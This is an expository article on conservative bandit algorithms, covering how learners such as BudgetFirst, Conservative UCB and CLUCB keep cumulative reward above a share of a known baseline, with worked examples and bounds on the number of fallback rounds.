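# Conservative bandits: how often a learner must fall back on a known baseline, and what that costs in regret

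## The problem of exploring without falling far below a known baseline

A conservative bandit algorithm learns by trial which of several actions has the highest average reward. While it learns, its total reward must always stay above a fixed share of what a baseline action would have earned by then. The baseline is already in use, and its average reward is known. The algorithm returns to the baseline whenever trying another action might bring its total below that share. If a better action exists, each return loses some reward, so the total loss from this protection depends largely on the number of returns.

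*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a small amount from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years, but the manager suspects that another design would earn significantly more and wants a learning algorithm to find it. Standard algorithms for this task experiment "wildly" at first, and Zonlex needs cash to operate, so it cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time.

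The usual remedy is an A/B test, which shows the alternatives to a small share of visitors (10%, say) for a limited period. Wu and colleagues point out that finding the best design this way may take too long when the two best designs perform similarly, and that stopping early gives up part of the possible gain. They see the same difficulty in dialogue systems, educational games and factory production, where a departure from established practice can do harm before it brings any benefit. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) argues for caution at the start because a manager who sees heavy losses will switch the algorithm off before it begins to beat the old strategy.

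### Bandits and regret

The mathematical model behind the example is the multi-armed bandit. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines and must repeatedly choose which one to play. The basic version has T rounds and a fixed set of actions, also called arms. In each round the learner plays one action and receives a random reward from that action's distribution, which is unknown to the learner and stays the same throughout. The important property of each distribution is its mean, the average reward that the action would yield over very many plays.

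The learner sees only the reward of the action it played, so it has to play an action to learn about it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but not how the same patient would have responded to another. A learner may miss the best action if it explores too little, but if it explores too much, it keeps playing actions that it has good reason to drop.

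Regret measures how well a learner handles this trade-off by adding up the reward it loses by not playing the best action in every round. If the best action has a mean reward of 0.6 and the learner plays one with a mean of 0.4, that round adds 0.2 to the regret. An action's gap is the best mean minus the action's own mean, and total regret is the sum, over all actions, of the gap times the number of plays.

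Strictly speaking, this quantity is the pseudo-regret, because it counts mean rewards and not the luck of individual draws. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer it for random rewards. Over T rounds, chance alone typically changes total reward by an amount of order √T, so a measure that includes those fluctuations cannot in general grow more slowly than √T. Pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Wu and colleagues favor it for a similar reason, since a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret captures the risk of exploration without random variation in the rewards obscuring it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, simply calls the same quantity regret, which is sufficient when the context is clear.

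### Confidence bounds and the UCB rule

An average from a few trials can be far from the true mean, so a learner uses confidence bounds to judge how far to trust it. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins puts an interval of radius √(2 log T / N) around each action's observed average, where T is the total number of rounds and N is the number of times the learner has played the action. The ends of the interval are the upper and lower confidence bounds. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every action's true mean lies inside its interval in every round.

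The intervals shrink slowly, since halving the radius takes four times as many plays. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an action played 100 times still has a radius of about 0.43, which rules out little of the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,840 plays.

In each round, the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound. An action's bound can be highest because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, so one rule covers both exploitation and exploration. A poor action drops out after a while.

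1. Its upper bound must be at least as high as the best action's upper bound, which in turn is at least the best mean.
2. Its upper bound can exceed its own mean by at most two radii. Its gap is therefore no larger than two radii.

Substituting the formula for the radius shows that the learner plays an action with gap Δ at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. For a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is again about 1,840. Wu and colleagues state that the total regret of standard UCB algorithms is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline.

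UCB has no mechanism to keep the learner's reward from falling far below the baseline's. It begins by trying every action, and in the early rounds its confidence intervals are so wide that a bad action looks nearly as promising as a good one. Its regret bound limits only the total over the whole run, which allows heavy losses in the first few hundred rounds.

### The constraint and the budget

Let μ0 be the baseline's mean reward and α the conservatism level, the share of the baseline's cumulative reward that the learner may lose. Wu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

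total mean reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) · μ0 · t, for every round t from 1 to T.

For Zonlex, α is 0.1. A smaller α is stricter. The failure probability δ allows for the chance that some confidence bound is wrong. Users can set δ as low as they like, but a lower δ makes the confidence intervals wider.

The total must stay above the floor in every round t, not only at the end of the run. Earlier algorithms by Tor Lattimore, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, finished above the floor but explored too much at the beginning to stay there throughout. The requirement applies to mean rewards. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026), which uses the same cumulative form, notes that an unlucky run of actual rewards may therefore dip below the floor without violating the requirement. Other versions constrain the actual rewards, the expected total or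 each single round, and they behave differently.

A running account makes the constraint easier to handle. The budget after t rounds is the learner's total mean reward minus (1 − α)μ0·t, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Playing an action with mean μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ0. For the baseline itself this comes to

μ0 − (1 − α)μ0 = αμ0,

so a baseline play always adds to the budget, by the small amount αμ0. Only actions with a mean below (1 − α)μ0 reduce it. An action slightly worse than the baseline still adds something.

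The running example comes from the simulated experiments of Wu and colleagues. The baseline has mean 0.5, four alternatives have means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and α is 0.1. The floor therefore rises by 0.45 per round.

| Action | Mean reward | Regret per play | Change in budget per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Best alternative | 0.6 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Each of the other three | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

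One baseline play thus offsets one play of a 0.4 action, and one play of the best alternative offsets three. A learner that played each of the four alternatives once, without playing the baseline, would average exactly 0.45, which is the floor. Whether it met the constraint would depend on the order. If the 0.6 action came first, the budget would run 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0. If it came last, the budget would run −0.05, −0.10, −0.15, 0, and the learner would break the constraint in the first three rounds despite ending with the same total. Three baseline plays beforehand would prevent this by adding 0.15 to the budget.

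This arithmetic assumes that the means are known, but a real learner knows only the baseline's. Before it has tried an alternative, it must allow for the possibility that the mean is zero, in which case playing that action would take 0.45 from the budget. The learner needs nine baseline plays to cover that. Much of the caution in conservative algorithms comes from the difference between the true budget and the budget the learner can prove it has.

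### Two counts and the regret they produce

A conservative algorithm contains an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, which proposes an action in each round. A safety test based on lower confidence bounds then decides whether the budget allows that action. If it does, the learner plays the action, and the round is called exploratory. Otherwise the learner plays the baseline, and the round is called a fallback round. The term "exploratory" is a little misleading, since it also covers rounds late in a run when the learner plays an action it has long recognised as the best.

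Kazerouni and colleagues write n_T for the number of fallback rounds among the first T and m_T = T − n_T for the number of exploratory ones. Splitting the sum that defines regret along the same line gives

regret = (regret of the m_T exploratory rounds) + (regret of the n_T fallback rounds).

In a fallback round the learner loses the best mean minus the baseline's mean. This is the baseline gap, Δ0. With a fixed set of actions the second term is exactly n_T·Δ0. In the setting of Kazerouni and colleagues the available actions can change from round to round, and the gap changes with them, so they use its largest value, Δ_h:

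regret ≤ (regret of the exploratory rounds) + n_T·Δ_h.

This inequality is bookkeeping and involves no probability. It is useful because existing theory covers the first term. In exploratory rounds the learner follows the inner algorithm, and there are at most T such rounds, so that algorithm's usual regret bound applies. Only n_T remains to be bounded. Later work has kept the same division. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), a paper on a related constraint, describes the result of Kazerouni and colleagues as having separate terms for learning and conservative exploration. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), where the learner sees only which of two options a user prefers, the regret bound also has one term for rounds in which the learner plays its own candidate and another for fallback rounds.

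In the running example, 1,000 fallback rounds add 100 to the regret. Each adds 0.1, less than the 0.2 from playing an action with mean 0.4. But when the baseline's mean is already known, playing it gives the learner no new information about the alternatives. The learner still has to make the higher-regret trials later, so the regret from the fallback rounds is added to the regret from those trials.

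### What the constraint limits

The constraint limits how far the learner may fall behind the baseline at each round, and this limit is tight only near the start. After t rounds the learner may be behind by αμ0·t, which in the running example is 0.05·t, or 1 unit of reward after 20 rounds and 500 units after 10,000. The limit grows linearly with time, whereas the number of times UCB plays poor actions grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

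Under the bound of 8 log T / Δ² plays per action, the three 0.4 actions together receive at most about 5,500 plays in a run of 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. Each play puts the learner another 0.1 behind the baseline, for a total loss of about 550 against an allowance of 500. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the loss is at most about 690 and the allowance is 5,000. These are worst-case losses, and they leave out what the 0.6 action earns above the baseline in the meantime. Once the learner plays that action regularly, the budget rises by 0.15 a round and the constraint soon stops mattering.

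A company that used a permanent A/B split to reserve 90% of its rounds for the baseline would have n_T = 0.9T however much it learned. In the running example, it would lose at least 900 over 10,000 rounds. By contrast, Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of fallback rounds in their algorithm, conservative linear UCB, stays below a limit that does not depend on the length of the run, as long as the confidence bounds hold. The fallback share n_T/T then tends to zero, and nearly every round in a long run is exploratory. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* contains a lemma to the same effect, titled "Fallback rounds are early".

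Kazerouni and colleagues also simulated the early phase, with 100 actions, 40,000 rounds and a baseline equal to the tenth-best action. The conditions were favourable because the learner knew the baseline's mean and the rewards followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumes. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the conservative algorithm's regret per round stayed flat while the learner kept to the baseline, then began to approach that of the unconstrained algorithm. The flat stretch was shorter for larger α. The unconstrained algorithm had much higher regret in the first rounds and broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, most often when α was small. The conservative algorithm did not break the constraint at any α they tried.

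## How the learner decides between its own choice and the baseline

A learner can meet the constraint by playing the baseline in one long block at the start, or by playing it a few rounds at a time whenever the budget runs low. The second approach usually needs far fewer baseline rounds, because the learner can use its early trials as evidence that later ones won't violate the constraint.

### BudgetFirst

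Wu and colleagues begin with the obvious solution, which they call BudgetFirst. The learner plays the baseline for a number of rounds set before the run starts, regardless of what it observes, and then runs UCB until the end.

The length of the opening block depends on how much UCB could lose afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable version of UCB has a total regret over T rounds of at most

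R_worst = c · √(K·T·log(log T / δ)),

where K is the number of alternatives and c is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. This is a limit on the loss relative to the best action. The loss relative to the baseline cannot be larger, since the best action pays at least as much as the baseline. Pseudo-regret also never decreases, so a limit for the whole run covers every shorter stretch of it. After t rounds the learner has therefore earned at least μ0·t − R_worst. That is above the floor of (1 − α)μ0·t once

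t ≥ R_worst / (αμ0).

Each round the learner plays the baseline adds αμ0 to the budget, and it keeps playing the baseline until the budget covers the worst-case loss from the arm UCB chooses.

In the running example, with 10,000 rounds, δ = 1/10,000 and c set to 1, R_worst is about 676. Dividing by 0.05 gives an opening block of about 13,500 rounds, which is longer than the run, so BudgetFirst never explores. Its regret is 0.1 in every round, or 1,000 in total. A cruder plan would do better. After 9,000 baseline rounds the learner has earned 4,500, which is the floor for round 10,000, so it could spend the last 1,000 rounds on actions that pay nothing. Wu and colleagues describe a similar plan in their Zonlex story, where the company collects enough revenue from the old page to be safe whatever happens in the rest of its five-year plan.

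BudgetFirst's opening block takes up a smaller share of a longer run, because its length grows only in proportion to √T, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. With the same δ and c, the block fills any run shorter than about 18,400 rounds, so the learner never explores. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the block takes up about 43,000 rounds and adds 4,300 to the regret. The block has to be long enough to cover UCB's worst case, even if the alternatives turn out to be easy to tell apart.

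### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB, the paper's main algorithm, replaces the fixed date with a test in every round. The learner must know K, μ0, α and δ, but not the length of the run. In round t it takes four steps.

1. For each alternative, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound. Means cannot be negative, so it replaces any negative lower bound with 0. For the baseline, whose mean it knows, both bounds equal μ0.
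2. It finds the action with the highest upper bound. This is the action that ordinary UCB would play.
3. It computes a pessimistic budget ξ_t. To do so it adds up the lower bounds of all its past plays, adds the lower bound of the proposed action, and subtracts the floor (1 − α)μ0·t.
4. If ξ_t is at least 0, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The sum in step 3 values every past play, however old, at the current lower bound for its action. An action with 50 past plays therefore contributes 50 times its current lower bound. When its confidence interval narrows, the learner can revise the value of all 50 plays upward.

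The constraint holds whenever every interval contains its true mean. In that case, if the learner plays its own proposal in round t, the true budget afterwards is at least ξ_t, because every mean is at least its lower bound, and the test ensures that ξ_t is not negative. If the learner plays the baseline, the budget rises by αμ0. Since the budget starts at 0, it never drops below 0. All the intervals are valid in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, so the constraint holds throughout the run with at least that probability.

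This argument holds for any method of proposing actions, not just UCB. A learner that proposed actions at random would be just as safe under the same test, though it might fall back far more often. But the argument requires valid confidence intervals. If a lower bound lies above the true mean, ξ_t can be positive when the true budget would fall below 0, and the learner would then break the constraint without detecting it.

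Fallback rounds don't change the alternatives' bounds, so the learner keeps proposing the same action until the budget is large enough to allow it. For the same reason, if the baseline ever has the highest upper bound, the learner plays it for the rest of the run. This adds no regret when the intervals are valid, since no alternative can then have a higher mean than the baseline.

The radius after s plays is √(ψ(s)/s), and Wu and colleagues offer two choices of the function ψ. Both assume that the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. The simple choice is ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ), which follows from a standard inequality once the failure probability has been divided among all actions and all possible numbers of plays. The other is tighter. With ζ = K/δ, it is

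ψ(s) = log max{3, log ζ} + log(2e²ζ) + [ζ(1 + log ζ) / ((ζ − 1) log ζ)] · log log(1 + s).

In the running example, ζ is 40,000 and the formula reduces to about 15.65 + 1.09 · log log(1 + s). As the number of plays s grows from 10 to 10,000, the formula's value rises from 16.6 to 18.1, while the simple choice rises from 35 to 76. A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning found the double logarithm "a little magical" and asked for a proof, some intuition and an estimate of how much it reduces regret.

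### The running example, round by round

To make Conservative UCB's behaviour in the running example easier to follow, we assume in the figures below that each action's observed average equals its true mean. We also use the tighter ψ with δ = 1/10,000.

At first every alternative has a lower bound of 0, so only baseline plays count toward the pessimistic budget. In total, n baseline plays contribute 0.5n, and the learner may explore in round t if 0.5n ≥ 0.45t. This first happens in round 10, after nine baseline plays. The learner tries one alternative, but a single reward leaves that action's lower bound at 0, so the learner must play the baseline nine more times before the test passes again in round 20. The pattern repeats every ten rounds.

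The baseline's mean, μ0, cancels out of this inequality. The first exploratory round comes at about round 1/α, and exploratory rounds then make up a share α of all rounds. For α = 0.1, this is the same share of traffic as in a 10% A/B test, but the learner allocates it differently because UCB soon starts to choose the action with the higher average more often.

The share can rise only when some lower bound becomes positive. For the best alternative, the radius must first shrink below 0.6, which takes 48 plays. For an action with mean 0.4, it takes 109 plays. With the simple ψ, the counts would be 142 and 353, so the tighter function cuts the wait to about a third.

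By the time the 0.6 action has had 48 plays, UCB has also played each of the 0.4 actions 27 times. That is 129 exploratory rounds, and since one round in ten is exploratory, the learner has reached round 1,290. Its true budget is then about 61, enough to cover 136 more plays of an action that earns nothing. The learner has been safe by a wide margin for hundreds of rounds but could not prove it, and its pessimistic budget in the test for that round was exactly 0.

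From there, the learner needs fewer baseline plays for each play of the 0.6 action. The action's lower bound is only 0.0025 after 48 plays, but one more play raises its total contribution to the pessimistic budget by about 0.3, because the narrower interval applies to all 49 plays. Until then, each play of this action used up 0.45 of the pessimistic budget, which took nine baseline plays to offset. Now each play uses up a net 0.15, which takes three. After about 200 plays, further plays of the 0.6 action add to the pessimistic budget. Each play of a 0.4 action still takes nine baseline plays to offset until that action's own lower bound becomes positive.

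| Round (approx.) | Plays of the 0.6 action | Plays of each 0.4 action | Fallback rounds so far | Exploratory share since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,290 | 48 | 27 | 1,161 | 10% |
| 1,990 | 100 | 45 | 1,755 | 15% |
| 2,890 | 200 | 70 | 2,480 | 19% |
| 4,140 | 440 | 108 | 3,375 | 28% |
| 4,490 | 650 | 130 | 3,450 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 5,750 | 267 | 3,450 | 100% |

The learner last falls back on the baseline near round 4,500, by which point it has done so about 3,450 times. From then on, the pessimistic budget grows faster than UCB's choices can use it up, so the learner always plays its own choice.

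Over 10,000 rounds, the fallback rounds add 345 to the regret and the plays of the 0.4 actions add about 160, for a total of about 505. Without the test, the same UCB rule would have a regret of about 176. The test nearly triples the regret at this horizon, but the total is still only half of BudgetFirst's. Over 100,000 rounds with the same δ, the fallback rounds would still add only 345, while BudgetFirst's opening block would add 4,300.

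Real runs will differ from this trace because noise in the first few dozen rewards can considerably change the length of the slow phase. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 48 rewards typically differs from the true mean by about 0.14. The lower bound of the 0.6 action would become positive after 31 plays if its observed average stayed near 0.75, but after 86 plays if the average stayed near 0.45.

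### Why interleaving helps

BudgetFirst fixes the length of its opening block before it has any data on the alternatives, so the block must be long enough to cover the worst case that UCB's regret bound allows. Conservative UCB instead uses a little of its budget on the alternatives as soon as it has any. The rewards from these trials narrow the confidence intervals, which raises the provable budget. In the trace, 129 trials spread over 1,290 rounds were enough that the next trials used less of the budget.

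Exploring early helps even if the learner explores no more often. The cruder plan from the Zonlex story, 9,000 baseline rounds followed by 1,000 free ones, has the same 10% share of exploratory rounds as the slow phase of Conservative UCB. But its trials all come at the end, when few rounds are left to use the results.

When its first choice fails the test, the learner could try another action before falling back on the baseline. Another reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper asked why the learner does not choose the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass. This would change nothing in the first 1,290 rounds of the trace, because all the alternatives have a lower bound of 0, so if one fails, they all do. Later, the 0.6 action could sometimes pass when a 0.4 action fails.

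Wu and colleagues consider playing the action with the highest lower bound, instead of the baseline, whenever the proposal fails. When the intervals are valid, this action adds at least as much to the budget as the baseline does and adds no more regret. They prefer this rule in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. It would make no difference in the trace, because the 0.6 action needs nearly 1,800 plays before its lower bound exceeds the baseline's 0.5, and the learner stops falling back long before then.

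### CLUCB: the same test for linear rewards

Conservative UCB learns about each action separately, which is slow when there are hundreds of them. It also needs a fixed set of actions, whereas a recommendation system may have new items to show every day. Kazerouni and colleagues extend the test to linear bandits. Each action has a known feature vector φ, a list of d numbers that describe it. Its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ*, φ⟩, where the parameter vector θ* is the same for all actions. The learner does not know θ*, but it learns something about θ*, and hence about other actions, from every reward it sees.

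The baseline is now a policy that selects one of the available actions in each round. The learner knows the mean reward of that action, but this is not enough to determine θ*. Past data from this policy provide information about θ* only in the directions that its actions cover.

Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB or CLUCB, has a confidence set for θ* in place of the separate intervals. After m exploratory rounds the learner computes a regularised least-squares estimate θ̂ from the rewards of those rounds. The confidence set contains every θ with

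‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β, where V = λI + Σ φφᵀ and ‖x‖_V = √(xᵀVx).

The sum runs over the feature vectors that the learner has explored, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps V invertible. Geometrically, the set is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions where the learner has many observations and wide where it has few. Its size depends on

β = σ√(d · log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·B,

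where σ measures the noise, D is the maximum length of a feature vector and B is the maximum length of θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* in all rounds.

To make its proposal, the learner looks for the action and the parameter in the set that together give the highest reward. To test the proposal, it looks for the parameter in the same set that makes its own record worst. Let z be the sum of the feature vectors from all past exploratory rounds plus that of the proposed action. The learner plays the proposal if

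(known baseline rewards from past fallback rounds) + min ⟨θ, z⟩ ≥ (1 − α) · (baseline rewards over all t rounds),

where the minimum is over all θ in the confidence set. For an ellipsoid this minimum has a simple form, ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z). If the learner has played a single action of length 1 m times, the deduction is about β√m. In Conservative UCB the corresponding deduction is √(ψ(m)·m), so uncertainty enters both tests in much the same way.

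The safety argument also applies here. If θ* is in the set, the learner included it when taking the minimum, so the true total is at least that minimum. Each fallback round adds a share α of the baseline's reward in that round to the budget. Kazerouni and colleagues conclude from this that CLUCB is at least as good as the baseline policy at all rounds, but the constraint guarantees only a share 1 − α of the baseline's cumulative reward.

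Using one worst-case parameter for the whole record is less pessimistic than using a separate one for each play. Suppose two explored actions have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, and the confidence set is a disc of radius 0.1. With separate parameters, each action could be 0.1 worse than its estimate, for a total of 0.2. No single parameter in the disc is that bad for both actions, and the largest combined shortfall is 0.1 · √2, or about 0.14.

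However, the first exploratory round may come later in CLUCB than in Conservative UCB. CLUCB starts with a confidence set that contains every parameter vector of length up to B. Some of these vectors give the proposed action a negative reward, and the algorithm does not raise negative values to 0. With B = 1, a feature vector of length 1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner needs 29 baseline rounds before its first exploratory round instead of nine.

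CLUCB leaves its confidence set unchanged after a fallback round, mainly because this simplifies the analysis. The action it proposes can still change between fallback rounds because the available actions may differ. When the baseline's rewards are unknown, the learner needs a modified test and also uses the data from fallback rounds.

### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on the running example, with about 4,000 simulated runs for each data point. In one experiment they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon from 2,000 to 100,000 rounds. They set δ to one divided by the horizon and plotted the expected regret per round.

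At a fixed horizon, the regret of Conservative UCB increased as the constraint became stricter. With α fixed at 0.1, its regret per round came close to that of ordinary UCB as the horizon grew. The trace shows the same pattern, because a limited number of fallback rounds matters less in a longer run. A version that had to learn the baseline's mean did only slightly worse than the one that knew it.

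BudgetFirst explores late even when the constraint is weak. With c = 1, it would not explore within 10,000 rounds for any α below about 0.135, and it would still begin with about 1,350 baseline rounds for α just under 1. The opening block of baseline rounds disappears only at α = 1, where both BudgetFirst and the version of Conservative UCB that knows μ0 have an advantage over ordinary UCB, which has to use trials to learn the baseline's mean.

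The comparison also included Unbalanced MOSS, one of Lattimore's earlier algorithms, which did very well on regret because it could explore early without regard to the floor. Part of Conservative UCB's regret therefore comes from staying above the floor throughout. It is unclear how large that part is in general, because both experiments used the same five means and a baseline only slightly worse than the best action.

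Kazerouni and colleagues used more varied problems. For each run of their simulations with 100 actions, they drew the feature vectors and θ* at random in four dimensions and kept only positive mean rewards. The noise had variance 1 and δ was 0.001. After all 40,000 rounds, CLUCB's regret per round was still closer to that of unconstrained linear UCB for larger values of α.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kazerouni and colleagues counted how often linear UCB broke the constraint over 70,000 rounds, in ten dimensions with noise of variance 4. At α = 0.01, linear UCB was below the floor in 26,561 rounds on average, or 38% of the run, while CLUCB never was. The average comes from only 20 runs, and the setting was hard for an unconstrained learner. The baseline's reward was the average of the second- and third-best actions, so even the best action could make up for early losses only slowly.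 The allowance was also small. With a baseline mean of 0.5 and α = 0.01, it grows by 0.005 per round, so the allowance alone would take 10,000 rounds to cover a shortfall of 50 from the first few hundred rounds.

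## Upper bounds on the number of fallback rounds

In the noiseless trace of the running example, Conservative UCB stops falling back near round 4,500, after about 3,450 fallback rounds. Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the learner must also stop falling back in noisy runs, provided no confidence bound fails. In both proofs, they consider the last fallback round and work out how much budget the learner could have saved by then without passing the test.

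### The last fallback round

Suppose the learner falls back for the last time in round τ. Before that round it has fallen back n times and played its own choice m times, so τ = n + m + 1 and the final count is n + 1. The safety test failed in round τ, which means that the reward the learner could prove was below the floor:

μ0·n + (lower bounds of the m exploratory plays) + (lower bound of the proposal) < (1 − α)μ0·(n + m + 1).

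The proposal's lower bound is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Each earlier fallback round adds μ0 to the left side and (1 − α)μ0 to the right, a difference of αμ0. Collecting these rounds on the left and everything else on the right gives

αμ0·n < (1 − α)μ0 + Σ [(1 − α)μ0 − lower bound],

where the sum runs over the m exploratory plays.

The left side is the budget that the fallback rounds have built up. The sum on the right is the pessimistic loss of the exploratory plays, which is the amount by which they would fall short of the floor if each earned only its action's current lower bound. While the learner is still falling back, the budget can exceed this loss by at most the floor for one round. An upper bound on the pessimistic loss therefore gives an upper bound on n.

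The trace illustrates the inequality. Near round 4,490, the 0.6 action has had 650 plays and its lower bound is about 0.435, which is 0.015 below the floor of 0.45 per round. Its pessimistic loss over those plays is therefore about 10. The three 0.4 actions have had 130 plays each and have lower bounds of 0.034, so their combined pessimistic loss is about 162. Adding 0.45 for the current round brings the total to about 172, and dividing by αμ0 = 0.05 gives the trace's 3,450 fallback rounds.

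The learner also plays the baseline when the baseline has the highest upper bound, and the argument so far does not cover these rounds because no test fails in them. They never occur if some alternative is better than the baseline and all intervals are valid, because that alternative's upper bound is then above μ0.

### Why the pessimistic loss has a maximum

Take an action with mean μ that the learner has played s times. If its interval is valid, the observed average is at most one radius below μ, and the lower bound is one radius below the average. The lower bound is therefore at least μ − 2√(ψ(s)/s). Summed over s plays, the pessimistic loss is at most

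((1 − α)μ0 − μ)·s + 2√(ψ(s)·s).

The first term is the action's true loss against the floor, and its sign depends on the action. The second term comes from uncertainty and grows only as √s.

If the action earns more than the floor requires, the first term is negative and grows in proportion to s, so it eventually outweighs the √s term. Let a be the surplus μ − (1 − α)μ0, and treat ψ as a constant, since it changes very slowly. The expression −a·s + 2√(ψ·s) reaches its maximum of ψ/a after ψ/a² plays. For the 0.6 action, a is 0.15 and ψ is about 17.7, so its pessimistic loss peaks at about 118 after roughly 800 plays.

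For an action that earns less than the floor requires, both terms grow with every play. UCB plays such an action at most 4ψ/Δ² + 1 times, because it plays an action only while twice its confidence radius is at least its gap Δ. An action with mean reward 0.4 has a gap of 0.2, so UCB plays it at most about 1,786 times. At that limit, its true loss against the floor is 0.05 · 1,786, or about 89, and the uncertainty term is about 357, for a total of about 446.

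In the running example, the sum of the four maxima and the μ0 for the last round, divided by 0.05, gives an upper bound of about 29,200 fallback rounds. Like the trace, this calculation uses δ = 1/10,000 and the tighter ψ.

### The published bound for independent actions

Wu and colleagues combine the cases in a single formula. With probability at least 1 − δ,

n_T ≤ (2K + 2)/(αμ0) + (1/(αμ0)) · Σ 6L / max{Δi, Δ0 − Δi},

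where the sum runs over the K alternatives, Δi is the gap of alternative i, and L = ψ(T) is the confidence function evaluated at the total number of rounds.

Δ0 − Δi equals μi − μ0, the advantage of alternative i over the baseline. An alternative therefore contributes little to the bound if it is clearly worse than the best action or clearly better than the baseline. It contributes most when its mean is halfway between the two, because Δi and Δ0 − Δi then both equal Δ0/2. UCB takes a long time to reject such an action, and playing it adds little to the provable budget in the meantime.

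The published proof contains a small error in how it values the exploratory plays. It assumes that the lower confidence bound is at most one radius below the true mean, but a valid interval only guarantees that it is at most two radii below. One radius would be correct if the observed average were never below the mean, as in the noiseless trace. With two radii, the same steps still work. The 6 in the formula becomes an 8, and the dependence on α, the gaps and L does not change.

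In the running example Δ0 is 0.1. The larger of the two quantities is 0.1 for the 0.6 action and 0.2 for each 0.4 action, so the published formula comes to

200 + 3,000L.

At 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, L is about 18.1 and the published bound is about 54,000 fallback rounds. With the corrected constant, the bound is 200 + 4,000L, or about 72,500. Neither bound is informative at this horizon, because a run of 10,000 rounds can't contain more than 10,000 fallback rounds. With δ set to one divided by the horizon, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the published bound first falls below the horizon at about 61,000 rounds and the corrected one at about 82,000.

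The combined formula is shorter but much looser. It uses a pessimistic loss of 8L/0.1, or about 1,450, for the 0.6 action, whereas the separate calculation gives 118. Treating each action separately reduces the bound from 72,500 to the 29,200 above, which is still more than eight times the count in the trace.

Most of the remaining difference arises because the proof lets every action reach its worst point at the same time. Each 0.4 action reaches a pessimistic loss of 446 only after 1,786 plays. In the trace, it has had 130 plays when the learner falls back for the last time, and its loss is 54. UCB plays a 0.4 action 1,786 times only in a long run, in which it also plays the 0.6 action many thousands of times. By then the 0.6 action's rewards have made the budget so large that the test no longer fails. A sharper proof would have to track the play counts of all actions together.

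### The same argument for linear rewards

CLUCB does not keep a separate interval for each action, so Kazerouni and colleagues bound the pessimistic loss of all exploratory plays at once. They assume that the baseline's mean reward is at least r_l in every round and that the best available action beats the baseline by at least Δ_l, which may be 0. The n fallback rounds before round τ therefore build up a budget of at least αr_l·n.

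Optimism limits how much the exploratory rounds can lose. If the confidence set contains θ*, the highest reward it allows for CLUCB's proposal is at least the true mean of the best action, and so at least the baseline's mean plus Δ_l. The proposal's true mean is below this optimistic value by at most the width of the confidence set in the direction of the proposal's feature vector φ. That width is at most 2β‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) is large when the learner has little data in the direction of φ.

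The safety test then values the record at the worst parameter in the set, which can take off about the same amount again. Relative to the baseline, the exploratory plays therefore have a total pessimistic loss of at most

4β · (sum of the norms ‖φ‖) − Δ_l·m,

where m now includes the proposal that failed the test.

It remains to show that the norms add up slowly. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, give a short proof based on the determinant of V, which measures how much data the learner has across all d directions. Adding an observation φ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + ‖φ‖². A play in a poorly known direction therefore raises it a lot. But the feature vectors have length at most D, so after m plays the determinant is at most (λ + mD²/d)^d. Comparing the two shows that the squared norms, each capped at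 1, add up to at most

2d · log(1 + mD²/(λd)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the norms themselves by √m times the square root of that expression. A learner can be very uncertain about a few plays or slightly uncertain about many, but the total uncertainty grows only a little faster than √m.

There is one more term to account for. The constraint allows a loss of α times the baseline's reward in every round, including the exploratory ones. Each exploratory round therefore contributes at least αr_l to the allowance in addition to its gain of Δ_l. Kazerouni and colleagues arrive at

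αr_l·n ≤ c·√m·log(2m/δ) − (Δ_l + αr_l)·m, with c = 8d(B√λ + σ).

This has the same form as the loss of a good action in the independent case, a term of order √m, up to a logarithm, minus a term proportional to m. The right side is positive only for a limited range of m. A calculus lemma in the paper puts its maximum at no more than

(16c² / 9(Δ_l + αr_l)) · [log(2ec√(2/δ) / (Δ_l + αr_l))]².

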